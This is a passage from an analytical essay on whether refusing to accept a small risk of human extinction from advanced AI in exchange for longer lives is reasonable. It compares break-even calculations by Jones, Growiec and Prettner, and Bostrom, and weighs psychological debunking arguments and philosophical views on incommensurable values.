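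The series may also push people towards a yes. After six refusals, a respondent may conclude that the researchers expect everyone to give in eventually, or may just want the questions to end. If the series starts with the smallest risk instead, people may accept it and then feel bound to keep accepting as the risk rises. Researchers could assign the order at random and compare the results. They should also let people say that they would never accept, and should not follow Baron and Leshner's software in asking for a new answer when someone's choices seem inconsistent.

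No series of questions can lower the risk to zero, so researchers cannot use one to prove that a remaining refusal is absolute. Other questions can narrow down the reason for refusing. A larger benefit, such as a thousand more years of life, might win over people who would accept the risk if they gained enough. Researchers could also describe a technology that carries a one in a million risk of extinction but prevents a one in 1,000 risk from a natural pandemic. People who care only about keeping the total risk low should accept that offer. People who think that nobody may build a machine that could kill everyone should still refuse, as should those who reject the question itself. Asking people to explain their refusal in their own words would help separate these two groups.

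Even a perfect version of this test would measure only stated preferences. For ordinary risks, economists can compare what people say with what they do, for example by looking at the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. They cannot make this comparison for extinction. Respondents have never faced the choice, they lose nothing by answering carelessly, and nobody would survive to learn from a bad outcome.

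People's actions on AI are also hard to interpret. Noetel reports that AI researchers and company chief executives put the chance of catastrophe at between 2% and 25%, and many of them keep building AI. They may think the benefits are worth the risk. They may also expect competitors to build the same systems if they stop, in which case their work is weak evidence of the risk they would choose for the world if the choice were theirs.

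## How much extinction risk would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

One way to judge whether the Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe were too cautious is to compare that 1% with the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which a gamble's expected gain equals its expected loss. Economists and philosophers have calculated break-even risks of extinction for advanced AI that range from about one in 90,000 to more than 90%.

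### Forty years against sixty

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years. A new technology would raise this to 60, but with probability p it would kill everyone at once. If the person cares only about how long they can expect to live, they should accept whenever (1 − p) × 60 is more than 40. The break-even risk is therefore one in three:

(1 − p) × 60 = 40, so p = 1/3

At a risk of 1%, they can expect 59.4 years with the technology and 40 without it, so refusing costs them 19.4 years.

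The offer looks just as generous when measured in money. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 40 years, $10 million comes to $250,000 for each year of life, which makes 20 extra years worth about $5 million. The calculation favours accepting a 1% risk of extinction only because the survey offered so much. The same figures imply that people should refuse that risk for any benefit worth less than about $100,000 each, such as slightly cheaper electricity.

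It is also possible to work backwards and ask how bad extinction would have to be for a refusal at 1% to make sense. Let L be the loss from extinction, measured in life-years per person now alive. The gamble has a 99% chance of gaining 20 years and a 1% chance of losing L, so refusing is right if:

0.01 × L > 0.99 × 20, so L > 1,980

That is about 50 times the 40 years the person would lose. It would be a strange value to put on one's own life, but extinction also prevents all later lives. If the population stayed at 8 billion, each further century would contain 100 life-years for every person now alive. Someone who counts future lives equally with present ones reaches 1,980 life-years if they expect humanity to last about another 2,000 years. If they give a future life only a hundredth of the weight of a present one, they need to expect humanity to last about another 200,000 years.

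A person can refuse a small extinction risk without holding an absolute value. If someone counts all future lives equally and expects humanity to last another billion years, L is a billion life-years per living person and the break-even risk is about one in 50 million. They would turn down the technology at a risk of one in a million and accept it at one in a billion.

This example assumes that only people alive today get the extra years. If later generations also lived longer, the benefit would grow along with the loss, and the answer could be very different.

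### More wealth or more years

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who would live if the AI were used and if it were not, giving less weight to later well-being, and finds the largest chance of extinction worth taking.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, and Jones writes it as γ. When γ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling. The table shows the break-even risk for three values of γ. The last column is for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

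| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling not far above today's level. Jones starts from the estimate that an average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If well-being in a year of life today is set at 6, the ceiling is then 7. If incomes would otherwise never grow, infinite wealth would be worth a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of the possible gain, so the break-even risk is one in 14, or 7.1%.

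The value of longer lives has no such ceiling in Jones's model. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each added year is worth as much as any other, apart from discounting. Jones describes these gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live. The acceptable risk therefore stays above 25% even when people care little about extra money.

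An extra century is far more than the 20 years in the Australian survey. If the AI in Jones's model raised life expectancy from 100 to 120 years without raising growth, the break-even risk would be about 9% for all three values of γ. That is lower than one in three, partly because 20 years is a smaller share of 100 than of 40, but well above 1%.

If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as Jones gives more weight to future generations, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite wealth is worth only a limited amount. In that extreme case, a cost-benefit calculation gives the same answer as an absolute refusal.

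If AI also lengthens lives, however, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. Jones explains this with a world where the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Future generations gain as much as the present one, so total life-years double. Someone who simply adds up life-years would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this, no matter how long humanity would otherwise last.

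That illustration is doubtful for at least two reasons. It requires the population to double, because births stay constant while people live twice as long. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not change. The illustration also treats the gamble as the only way for anyone to live longer, but later generations might develop the same medicine more safely.

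The results also depend on how dangerous the AI is. In a simpler model, Jones supposes that AI brings 10% growth for as long as people run it, with a constant risk of extinction each year. With log utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk has reached 33%. At 2%, the best choice is never to start, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell which case applies.

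Jones's calculations treat the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, as Parfit would have, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable extinction risk.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. In the model, AI takes over the economy's main decisions. Consumption then grows much faster than today's 1.75% a year if the AI's goals fit with human flourishing, and everyone dies immediately if they don't. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction when growth rises to 30% a year and the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. Risk aversion here is the same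 quantity as Jones's γ.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, based on studies of how individuals behave. By that standard, the Australians who refused a 1% risk were not too cautious, at least if they had extinction in mind.

When risk aversion is 2, though, Jones's figure for faster growth is more than 4,000 times as high as Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from the value each model places on being alive. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero for someone with a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. People in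 Growiec and Prettner's model are already so close to the maximum possible well-being that almost no amount of growth is worth a risk to their lives. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value of six and kept their other assumptions, their limit would have been about 16% instead of 0.28%.

Jones's value is better supported, because it comes from the $10 million that policymakers already use. But that figure concerns small risks to individuals, and nobody has measured what a year of life is worth when everyone might die together. Growiec and Prettner observe that people may be more willing to risk their own death than humanity should be to risk extinction, since others can still have children after one person dies.

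The discount rate also matters, especially if extinction comes later. With risk aversion at 1.5, the planner would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a discount rate of 3%, well-being that far ahead counts for about 0.3% as much as well-being today. Anyone who cares as much about people born in 200 years as about people alive now will reject this conclusion. Growiec and Prettner find that without discounting, certain extinction is unacceptable at any date, because it exchanges an infinite future for a finite one.

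A planner may also accept a large risk and still strongly want to reduce it. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to give up the technology. But if the same planner could pay for safety, they would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. A break-even risk is the most that someone would accept when nothing safer is available, so it doesn't justify passing up a safer option.

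The people who make the decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies. If such people have a risk aversion of 1 and the public has a risk aversion of 1.5, both groups could calculate correctly and reach extinction risk limits of 45% and 0.28%, respectively.

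### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Nobody in these models is sure to die soon without AI, but everyone now alive will die eventually. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient might die during surgery, but would otherwise die of the disease. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who already exist, or will exist whatever we decide, count morally.

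Bostrom's simplest model uses the same arithmetic as the example of 40 and 60 years, but with a much larger benefit. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. The break-even condition is then:

(1 − p) × 1,400 = 40, so p ≈ 97%

Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, for which the limit is one in three. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life today, that limit would rise to two in three.

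The simplest model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 years, but Bostrom warns that most people don't value years that way. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. To adjust for this, Bostrom uses a curve, based on health economics research, that values each extra year a little less than the one before. In the simple example, without discounting, the curve lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 33% to about 26% for 20 extra years, and from 97% to about 93% for 1,400 years of life. Both limits are still far above the risk the Australians turned down.

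Another weakness is that the model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Waiting might make it safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, it is best to wait a little over nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the actual system to test.

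All of these results leave out people who might live later. If we include another billion years of human history, and assume that only people now alive would get the longer lives, the limit for the 1,400-year offer drops from 97% to about one in 700,000. A longer delay also becomes much more attractive, because it greatly harms the present generation but takes away only a tiny part of humanity's future. Bostrom, who left this side of the question for later work, notes that a 2003 paper had already shown that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

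In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises this omission and also argues that Bostrom's models replace people's preferences with a measure of their well-being. Someone may want humanity to continue after their own death, and the number of healthy years they can expect doesn't reflect that wish. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those alive today. Haggstrom suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage.

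Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom considers this too easy a defence, because policymakers and the heads of AI companies may still treat the numbers as advice. Working out what follows from caring only about people alive today is still useful, partly because it shows how much of the case against the gamble depends on other concerns.

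### Extra weight for the worst outcome

All of these calculations weight each outcome by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may instead give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. This extra weight is separate from the curvature of utility, which concerns how good each outcome is.

A person who follows the rule starts with the value of the worst outcome. They then add the improvement that a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight that can be smaller than the chance of getting it. In the example of 40 and 60 years, the worst outcome is immediate death, which counts as zero, and the improvement is 60 years of life. Suppose the person's weight is the square of the probability, so that a 90% chance counts as only 81%. The break-even risk falls from 33% to about 18%:

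(1 − p)² × 60 = 40, so p ≈ 18%

The table applies the same weighting to the other calculations, treating life after survival as a single sure outcome.

| Calculation | Ordinary break-even risk | With extra weight on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more years, present people only | 33% | 18% |
| 20 more years, with a billion years of future people at stake | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Jones, faster growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
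| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | 16% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | 83% |

Squaring the chance of survival cuts small break-even risks roughly in half, a modest change compared with the differences between the rows. Under Buchak's rule, a person who cared only about their own 40 or 60 years could justify refusing a 1% risk only by raising the chance of survival to a power of more than 40. They would value a 90% chance of winning a prize at less than 2% of the prize, and hardly anyone is that cautious about other gambles. Concern for future people explains the refusal much more easily.

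No single row of the table can serve as the benchmark for public opinion. Refusing a 1% risk looks far too cautious by Bostrom's limit of 97% and not quite cautious enough by a limit of one in 50 million, which would also rule out risks thousands of times smaller. The rows differ mainly in whose lives count, what the benefit is and how much a year of life is worth compared with money. Better forecasts of AI risk would not settle any of these questions. Critics who call the public's refusal excessive therefore have to say which calculation they are using and defend its value judgments.

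## Is refusing to trade survival a mistake in reasoning?

A break-even calculation can show that a refusal is too cautious by one set of values, but people who hold other values have no reason to accept that conclusion. Some psychologists instead criticise how people arrive at their refusals. If someone refuses because they are applying a rule without remembering what it is for, or because they have overlooked half of the deaths, their reasoning seems to be mistaken, however bad extinction would be.

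*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) lists several ways people choose worse results over better ones. For example, they prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts, ignore deterrence when deciding on punishments, and resist coercive reforms they think would do good. Baron argues that this happens because people learn rules that give good results in a limited range of cases, become committed to them, and keep applying them where they no longer serve their purpose.

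Spranca and colleagues compare this to a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, then applies the same rule to a trapezoid. If the trapezoid has parallel sides of 10 and 6 centimetres and a height of 4, the pupil may get 40 square centimetres instead of 32. A teacher can prove the mistake by cutting up the shape and measuring it. Critics can't measure a refusal to risk extinction, so they have to find the mistake in some other way.

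### Do people ignore how much is at stake?

Baron argues that people with protected values judge the act and neglect the amount of harm. For example, some opponents of abortion want their government to stop funding foreign family-planning programmes that perform abortions, even if the government's money pays for none of the abortions and other spending makes them rarer. These opponents don't seem to be trying to reduce the number of abortions.

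A person who thought about extinction in this way would reject a risk of one in a billion as firmly as a risk of 1%. Counting only people now alive, the first amounts to about eight expected deaths and the second to 80 million. Anyone who hasn't noticed this difference has missed something important, though a person who has noticed it may still have a reason to reject both risks equally firmly.

The evidence that people with protected values neglect quantity is mixed. They appeared least sensitive to the number of species at stake under one method of questioning and most sensitive under another. People also neglect quantity when they are willing to trade. In one study that Baron describes, people said they would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In another, people would pay just 57% more to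 preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one.

These people were naming prices, so a refusal to name one can't explain their neglect of quantity. The same neglect could lead someone to accept a 1% risk of extinction because 1% sounds small. If respondents pay little attention to numbers, that is a reason to distrust their acceptance of a trade as well as their refusal.

Another partial reply to the criticism is that extinction already involves the largest possible number of deaths, so nobody who refuses to risk it is treating a trivial loss as a disaster. But the probability of extinction and the size of the benefit can still vary. The reply therefore works for people who refuse a 1% risk, but much less well for those who would refuse at any odds without considering them.

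### The deaths that nobody causes

Roughly 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent some of those deaths, refusing to build it would also let people die, and critics suspect that people overlook this. The psychologist Christopher Anderson has suggested a possible reason. When people act, they usually find out what happened, but when they don't act, they seldom find out what would have happened if they had. Over a lifetime, this may lead them to see action as riskier than it is. Spranca and colleagues suggest a more self-serving reason, that the distinction between acts and omissions lets people limit what they owe to others.

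The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions is a rule of thumb. A murderer usually wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who lets a stranger drown may have no such wish, and someone else may still come to help. This makes harmful acts worse most of the time, and people apply the distinction even where the usual differences are missing. A company that builds a risky AI doesn't want anyone to die, and probably nobody will, so on Sunstein's account much of what normally makes killing worse than letting die is absent.

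But responsibility still matters. A drug company whose product kills patients may owe their families compensation, but a company that decides not to develop a drug owes nothing to the people it might have cured. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) found signs that people care about this kind of responsibility even when it gets in the way of doing the most good. More than 400 judges, legislators, company executives, economists, environmentalists and waste experts in the United States answered its questionnaire.

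In one survey case, a company had broken the rules and left waste at a remote site where it could harm nobody. Identical waste from a defunct firm was endangering people near a growing town. Cleaning up either site would cost the same, yet 51% of respondents would rather make the company clean up its own harmless waste than the dangerous waste. Baron and colleagues call this preference a bias, but add that it is built into the law, possibly for good reason.

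Another question compared two communities with the same cancer-causing chemical in their water. In one, the chemical came from a company that had gone out of business, leaving nobody to answer for the pollution. In the other, it came naturally from the ground. More than 90% of respondents thought the two cleanups equally important. The two questions differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people can take natural harm seriously and still think that those who cause harm have special duties.

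This defence has limits, because a death harms the person who dies just as much no matter how responsible anyone else is. Suppose an AI carried a small risk of extinction but would prevent a natural risk ten times as large. An official who turned it down just to avoid blame would be putting a clear conscience ahead of everyone's safety. The usual survey offer is different, because it offers extra years of life in return for the risk, rather than protection from a greater danger.

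### The pull of zero

People sometimes give up a larger reduction in risk for the satisfaction of removing one risk completely. Baron and colleagues tested this with two cities whose landfills were causing cancer, 8 cases a year in the larger city and 4 in the smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways to spend a limited budget. The table shows how many cases each plan would leave. One plan cleaned the smaller city's landfill completely. Half the respondents read that this plan would leave 6 cases in the larger city, and the other half read that it would leave 7.

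| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller city's landfill completely | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's landfill | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When all three plans prevented 6 cases, 18% of respondents ranked the complete cleanup first. That is hardly evidence of a bias, since random ranking would have put it first a third of the time. The other version gives stronger evidence. In that version the complete cleanup prevented only 5 cases and should have come last, but 42% did not put it last and 11% put it first. Economists and waste experts were the least likely to favour the complete cleanup.

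Baron and colleagues call their conclusions about bias tentative, because they couldn't tell from a postal questionnaire why people answered as they did. Some respondents may have ranked the plans carelessly. Others may have thought a clean site would need no more monitoring, which would save money for the other site.

Laboratory studies suggest a more general cause. Baron describes how people comparing a certain state of health with a gamble give extra weight to the certain one. They may take it as their starting point and see the gamble as a possible loss, and losses usually matter more to people than gains. Keeping the world as it is still leaves a risk of extinction from a pandemic or a nuclear war, but in a survey about AI it can look like the certain option. Respondents who think that refusing would eliminate the risk of extinction are wrong about a fact, whatever their values.

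Extinction differs from a few cancer cases because nobody can make up for it elsewhere or repair it later. This is a good reason to want the total risk to be very low, but it does not justify spending extra to bring one part of the total to zero. Suppose a government can either remove the last 0.1% risk of extinction from AI or cut the risk from engineered pandemics from 2% to 1%. Removing the AI risk lowers the total from about 2.1% to about 2%, while cutting the pandemic risk lowers it to about 1.1%, so anyone who fears extinction because it is irreversible should choose to cut the pandemic risk.

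A person who chose AI could be making a mistake by their own standards, or they could think that a risk people create is worse than an equal risk from elsewhere. An asteroid would be a better example than a pandemic for distinguishing these explanations, since people could also engineer a pandemic. The Australian survey didn't test for this bias, since turning down a 1% risk doesn't show what someone would sacrifice to reduce a risk from 0.1% to zero.

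### Good rules in unusual cases

Sunstein's account of acts and omissions is part of a wider theory of moral heuristics, published in 2005. A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually with good enough results. Sunstein argues that many firm moral convictions, such as "do not knowingly cause a death" and "do not tamper with nature", are heuristics that are useful in ordinary life but lead to errors when people treat them as universal principles.

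Sunstein gives the example of two companies. One knows that its product will kill 10 of its 10 million customers. The other knows that its product gives each of its 10 million customers a one in a million chance of dying. Both could have removed the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicts, without having tested it, that people would want to punish the first company more, even though the two have done the same thing.

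An experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff gives the theory better support. They asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. Drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two thirds chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk. People who saw only the totals, 2% and 1.01%, chose the lower one. Sunstein thinks people are misapplying a sound rule against rewarding betrayal, because an airbag can't betray anyone the way a babysitter can.

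If people built an AI to lengthen their lives and it killed them instead, that would be the same sort of betrayal. Someone who preferred a 2% natural risk of extinction to a total risk of 1.01%, only because 0.01 percentage points of the total came from a protective AI, would be making the same kind of choice as the car buyers.

Koehler and Gershoff replied that their participants might have been reasonable, because when a safety device kills someone, the family may stop trusting manufacturers and regulators and feel less safe in general. Sunstein answered that few buyers would double their own risk of death to spare others those feelings. He also called the defence circular, since people would have those feelings only because they already mind betrayal so much. The charge of circularity seems too quick, because distress is a real harm even if its cause is unreasonable. But the defence works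 poorly for extinction, because no families would be left to feel that distress.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attributed the problem to the setting in which people decide rather than the rule they follow. Jurors may ignore whether a punishment will deter anyone, but courts ask them only to judge one defendant and don't give them the information to do more. A legislature can consider deterrence instead. Like jurors, survey respondents have a narrow task and little information. They read a few sentences about a technology and can't ask whether five more years of research would make it safer. Refusing may be a sensible response to a question that leaves out the options they would most like to consider.

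Other commentators doubted that Sunstein had shown how a heuristic differs from a principle. Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio observed that every legal rule eventually meets a case in which it gives an unwanted result, so such a case doesn't prove that a rule is only a shortcut. Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright thought that general principles, including "maximise utility", can mislead people as heuristics do.

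Barbara Fried proposed that a conviction counts as a principle if a person examines it hard, alongside their other principles, and still holds it as an end in itself. "Never gamble with humanity" may pass this test for some people, who might examine it for years and keep it for its own sake. For others, it may be short for "no realistic benefit is worth that much risk", and they should drop it when the risk becomes small enough.

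Sunstein is especially suspicious of intuitions about bizarre cases, such as Martians who will destroy the world unless someone tortures a child. The offer of 20 extra years for everyone at a 1% risk of extinction is almost as remote from ordinary life. But if its strangeness makes people's refusals unreliable, it also undermines any decision to accept. It casts doubt on the intuitions needed for the calculation as well, such as how much worse extinction is than losing 20 years of life. Sunstein also accepts that people may do better following a firm rule than judging each case afresh, because they are often wrong or self-serving when they decide to make an exception.

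### What giving way proves

Some people abandon their refusal when a questioner finds the right example. Baron and Leshner cite an older American survey in which 89% of people believed in free speech for all, no matter what their views, but only 29% would allow groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan to express theirs on public television. As Baron and Leshner point out, people can think that everyone has a right to speak without thinking that everyone has a right to a television programme, so the survey does not show that most respondents never really believed in free speech for all.

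Tetlock found a clearer change of mind in small pilot experiments on genetic engineering. Most people at first opposed proposals such as designer babies, but opposition fell significantly when they imagined that China was modifying its population and raising its average IQ to 165. Most of those who still objected said this could never happen, so Tetlock suspects they might also change their minds if it did.

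If a person accepts a trade they had refused, their refusal was not absolute or no longer is, but that doesn't show which answer was better. A juror who changes their vote after ten hours of argument may have heard a good reason or may just be tired. Someone who accepts an extinction risk after hearing about China may have noticed a danger they had overlooked, or may have focused on the rivalry and lost sight of the risk to everyone.

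People can also sincerely say "never" while knowing that exceptions are possible. Baron and Leshner describe a utilitarian argument for this, using the example of terrorism. Most political terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, but in hindsight almost none were right, so it is better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. Someone could similarly admit that risking humanity for gain might be worthwhile in some case, but refuse to trust anyone who claimed to have found one.

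David Pizarro and Eric Luis Uhlmann suggested judging people by their own standards instead. In a study they described, managers judged an employee who failed to post a package on time. Both liberals and conservatives were harsher when the delay had serious consequences. When asked to consider how they would have reacted if the consequences had been mild, the liberals softened their punishment, but the conservatives saw nothing wrong with judging by results. By this test, judging by results was a mistake for the liberals but not for the conservatives. Researchers could show people their answers for risks of 1% and one in a billion, and ask which ones they stand by. Sunstein correctly objects that people who feel no embarrassment may still be wrong, but the critic then has to explain what makes them wrong.

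### The premise these arguments share

Philosophers call this style of criticism a debunking argument. The critic explains why people hold a belief and concludes that they should trust it less, because the explanation has little to do with whether the belief is true. Psychologists have used such explanations successfully for beliefs about facts. Most people guess that more words in a novel end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter. They must be wrong, because every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" in that position. The explanation is that words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, but psychologists already knew the guess was wrong without it.

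To debunk a refusal in the same way, a critic needs an independent standard for the right answer. Otherwise, the critic has explained why people refuse but not shown that they shouldn't. Sunstein relied on weak consequentialism, a modest standard which holds that a law's consequences matter, other things being equal, to what the law should be. Matthew Adler pointed out that this standard is ambiguous. It may mean only that consequences count for something, which a person can accept while still thinking that a ban on gambling with humanity outweighs them. If it instead means that consequences matter enough to override the ban, the refusal is a mistake, but the critic has assumed what they had to prove.

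Baron thinks Sunstein was too cautious and defends utilitarianism openly. In Baron's view, neither intuition nor wide agreement can justify a standard, because people need the standard to correct intuitions that almost everyone may share. Baron instead starts by dividing decisions into acts (the options), states (the uncertain facts) and outcomes (what follows from an act in a given state). People have beliefs about the states and values concerning the outcomes. The best act is then the one expected to achieve those values most fully, taking everyone's into account.

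In the offer of 20 extra years, the acts are accepting and refusing, the states are that the technology is safe or deadly, and the outcomes are longer lives, everyone's death, or life as it is now. If only these outcomes count, it makes no difference who built the technology or whether anyone agreed to the risk. But someone who cares about consent can describe the outcomes more fully. They may think that 20 extra years are worse if a company gambled with everyone's life to provide them than if there had been no gamble. Under Baron's analysis, their refusal is then no longer a mistake. To rule out such descriptions, Baron would need a separate argument that consent matters only through its effects, and people disagree about that.

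Baron also argues that people should be willing to trade any value for enough of another. Suppose some people place infinite value on yew trees, while others place infinite value on patients' access to a cancer drug made from them. A decision-maker who accepts both values has no way to choose between them. Even if twice as many people sided with the patients, the two sides would still be equal, although an extra reason ought to break a tie.

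This is a serious problem for a society with conflicting absolute values. It is less of a problem for one person who puts human survival first, because they can choose whichever option makes survival most likely and use other values to decide between equally safe options. Those other values would almost never matter, though, because two options are hardly ever exactly equally safe. Most people would find that hard to live with, but it is not a contradiction.

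Baron has a less ambitious argument for people who reject utilitarianism. If someone cares about consequences, they should want to correct habits that make consequences worse. The argument doesn't depend on agreement about the foundations of ethics, but it also doesn't show that refusing a 1% risk is such a habit. Someone who cares about consequences for future generations has a strong reason to refuse that risk. The argument is stronger against a person who says they care only about consequences but would refuse a vast benefit however small the risk.

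The word "bias" can make the case that refusing to trade is a mistake sound stronger than it is. Baron calls a measure of people's values biased if their answers ignore something that should affect them, given the purpose of measuring. "No amount" is a useless answer when the purpose is to put a price on a forest, but a person who gives it isn't necessarily mistaken about the forest.

Critics can also use debunking arguments against utilitarianism. The philosopher Peter Singer welcomed Sunstein's theory because it weakens a common objection to utilitarianism, that it conflicts with people's intuitions. But Singer grants that utilitarianism must also rest on a fundamental intuition about what is good. Sunstein notes that opponents could call utilitarianism a heuristic too, one that usually works well but sometimes leads to serious mistakes. Weighing outcomes by their probabilities is a good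 habit for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because its gains and losses average out. Humanity can go extinct only once, and no later gains could offset that loss. Decision theorists have other arguments for using expected value in a single gamble, but those arguments depend on the continuity axiom, which a person with an absolute value rejects.

### Which refusals could be mistakes

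These arguments apply most strongly to someone who says that no probability above zero is acceptable. They may be neglecting the difference between 80 million expected deaths and eight, or imagining that refusal would make humanity completely safe. If so, explaining the numbers should make them reconsider. If they understand the numbers and still refuse, critics can point out how much the rule sacrifices, but they can't show that it is an error without arguing that every value should be open to trade-offs.

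People who would accept the trade at a lower risk are already weighing gains against losses. The criticisms of absolute rules don't apply to them, and agreeing to a better offer doesn't make their earlier refusal insincere. They may still have forgotten the people the technology might save. A survey could check this by mentioning those people. If their answers stay the same, the remaining disagreement is about how bad extinction is, how likely it is or whose lives count.

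Critics mainly accuse people who object to the act of building the technology of omission bias or of relying on heuristics that misfire. Whether these criticisms are right depends on whether it matters morally who creates a risk, and psychologists can't settle that by explaining why people think it does. The criticisms are even weaker against someone who objects to a company making the decision alone, because that person may accept the calculation and simply want a vote.

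People who reject the question have not given a figure that could be called too high. They may be relying on a rule that decent people don't compare lives with ordinary goods. Sunstein would say this rule leads to mistakes when someone has to make the comparison. Survey respondents don't have to, and they lose nothing by declining. But a minister who must decide whether to license the technology will end up either allowing it or blocking it, even if they refuse to think about the comparison.

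## Could refusing be right even when the calculation favours the gamble?

Even if critics can't prove that a refusal is a mistake, that isn't a reason to refuse. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several reasons that could justify refusing even when the calculation clearly favours accepting. If only people now alive count, for example, it clearly favours taking a 1% risk of extinction for 20 extra years of life. Most of these writers were discussing smaller matters, such as a friendship or a job.

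### Refusing to put a price on a friend

*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who will end a close friendship. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might agree. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory Chang examines, held that this reaction is part of what friendship is. He also held that friends must believe friendship and money can't be compared, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In Raz's view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends make no mistake, but they are incapable of having friends. By analogy, someone who names the benefit for which they would gamble with humanity's survival may not value humanity in the right way.

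Chang replies that if friendship and money can't be compared, neither is better, so their worth gives nobody a reason to keep the friend rather than take the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's own example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because a slight improvement in the legal career wouldn't make it the better choice. The person could reasonably choose either one. If survival and 20 extra years were related in the same way, accepting the gamble would be as reasonable as refusing it. Someone who thinks people ought to refuse needs the stronger claim that survival is better.

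Chang thinks that people who call friendship incomparable with money usually mean that it is far better, as when someone says there is no comparison between a great restaurant and McDonald's. Chang calls one good "emphatically better" than another if it would still be better no matter how much of the other was added. A close friendship might be emphatically better than a million dollars, but Chang would rate the million dollars above a stiff acquaintance with the local butcher, which is also a friendship of sorts. In the same way, humanity's survival could be worth more than any quantity of luxuries, even if three more seconds of one person's life are not. The definition doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should be treated more like losing all of humanity or more like losing the three seconds.

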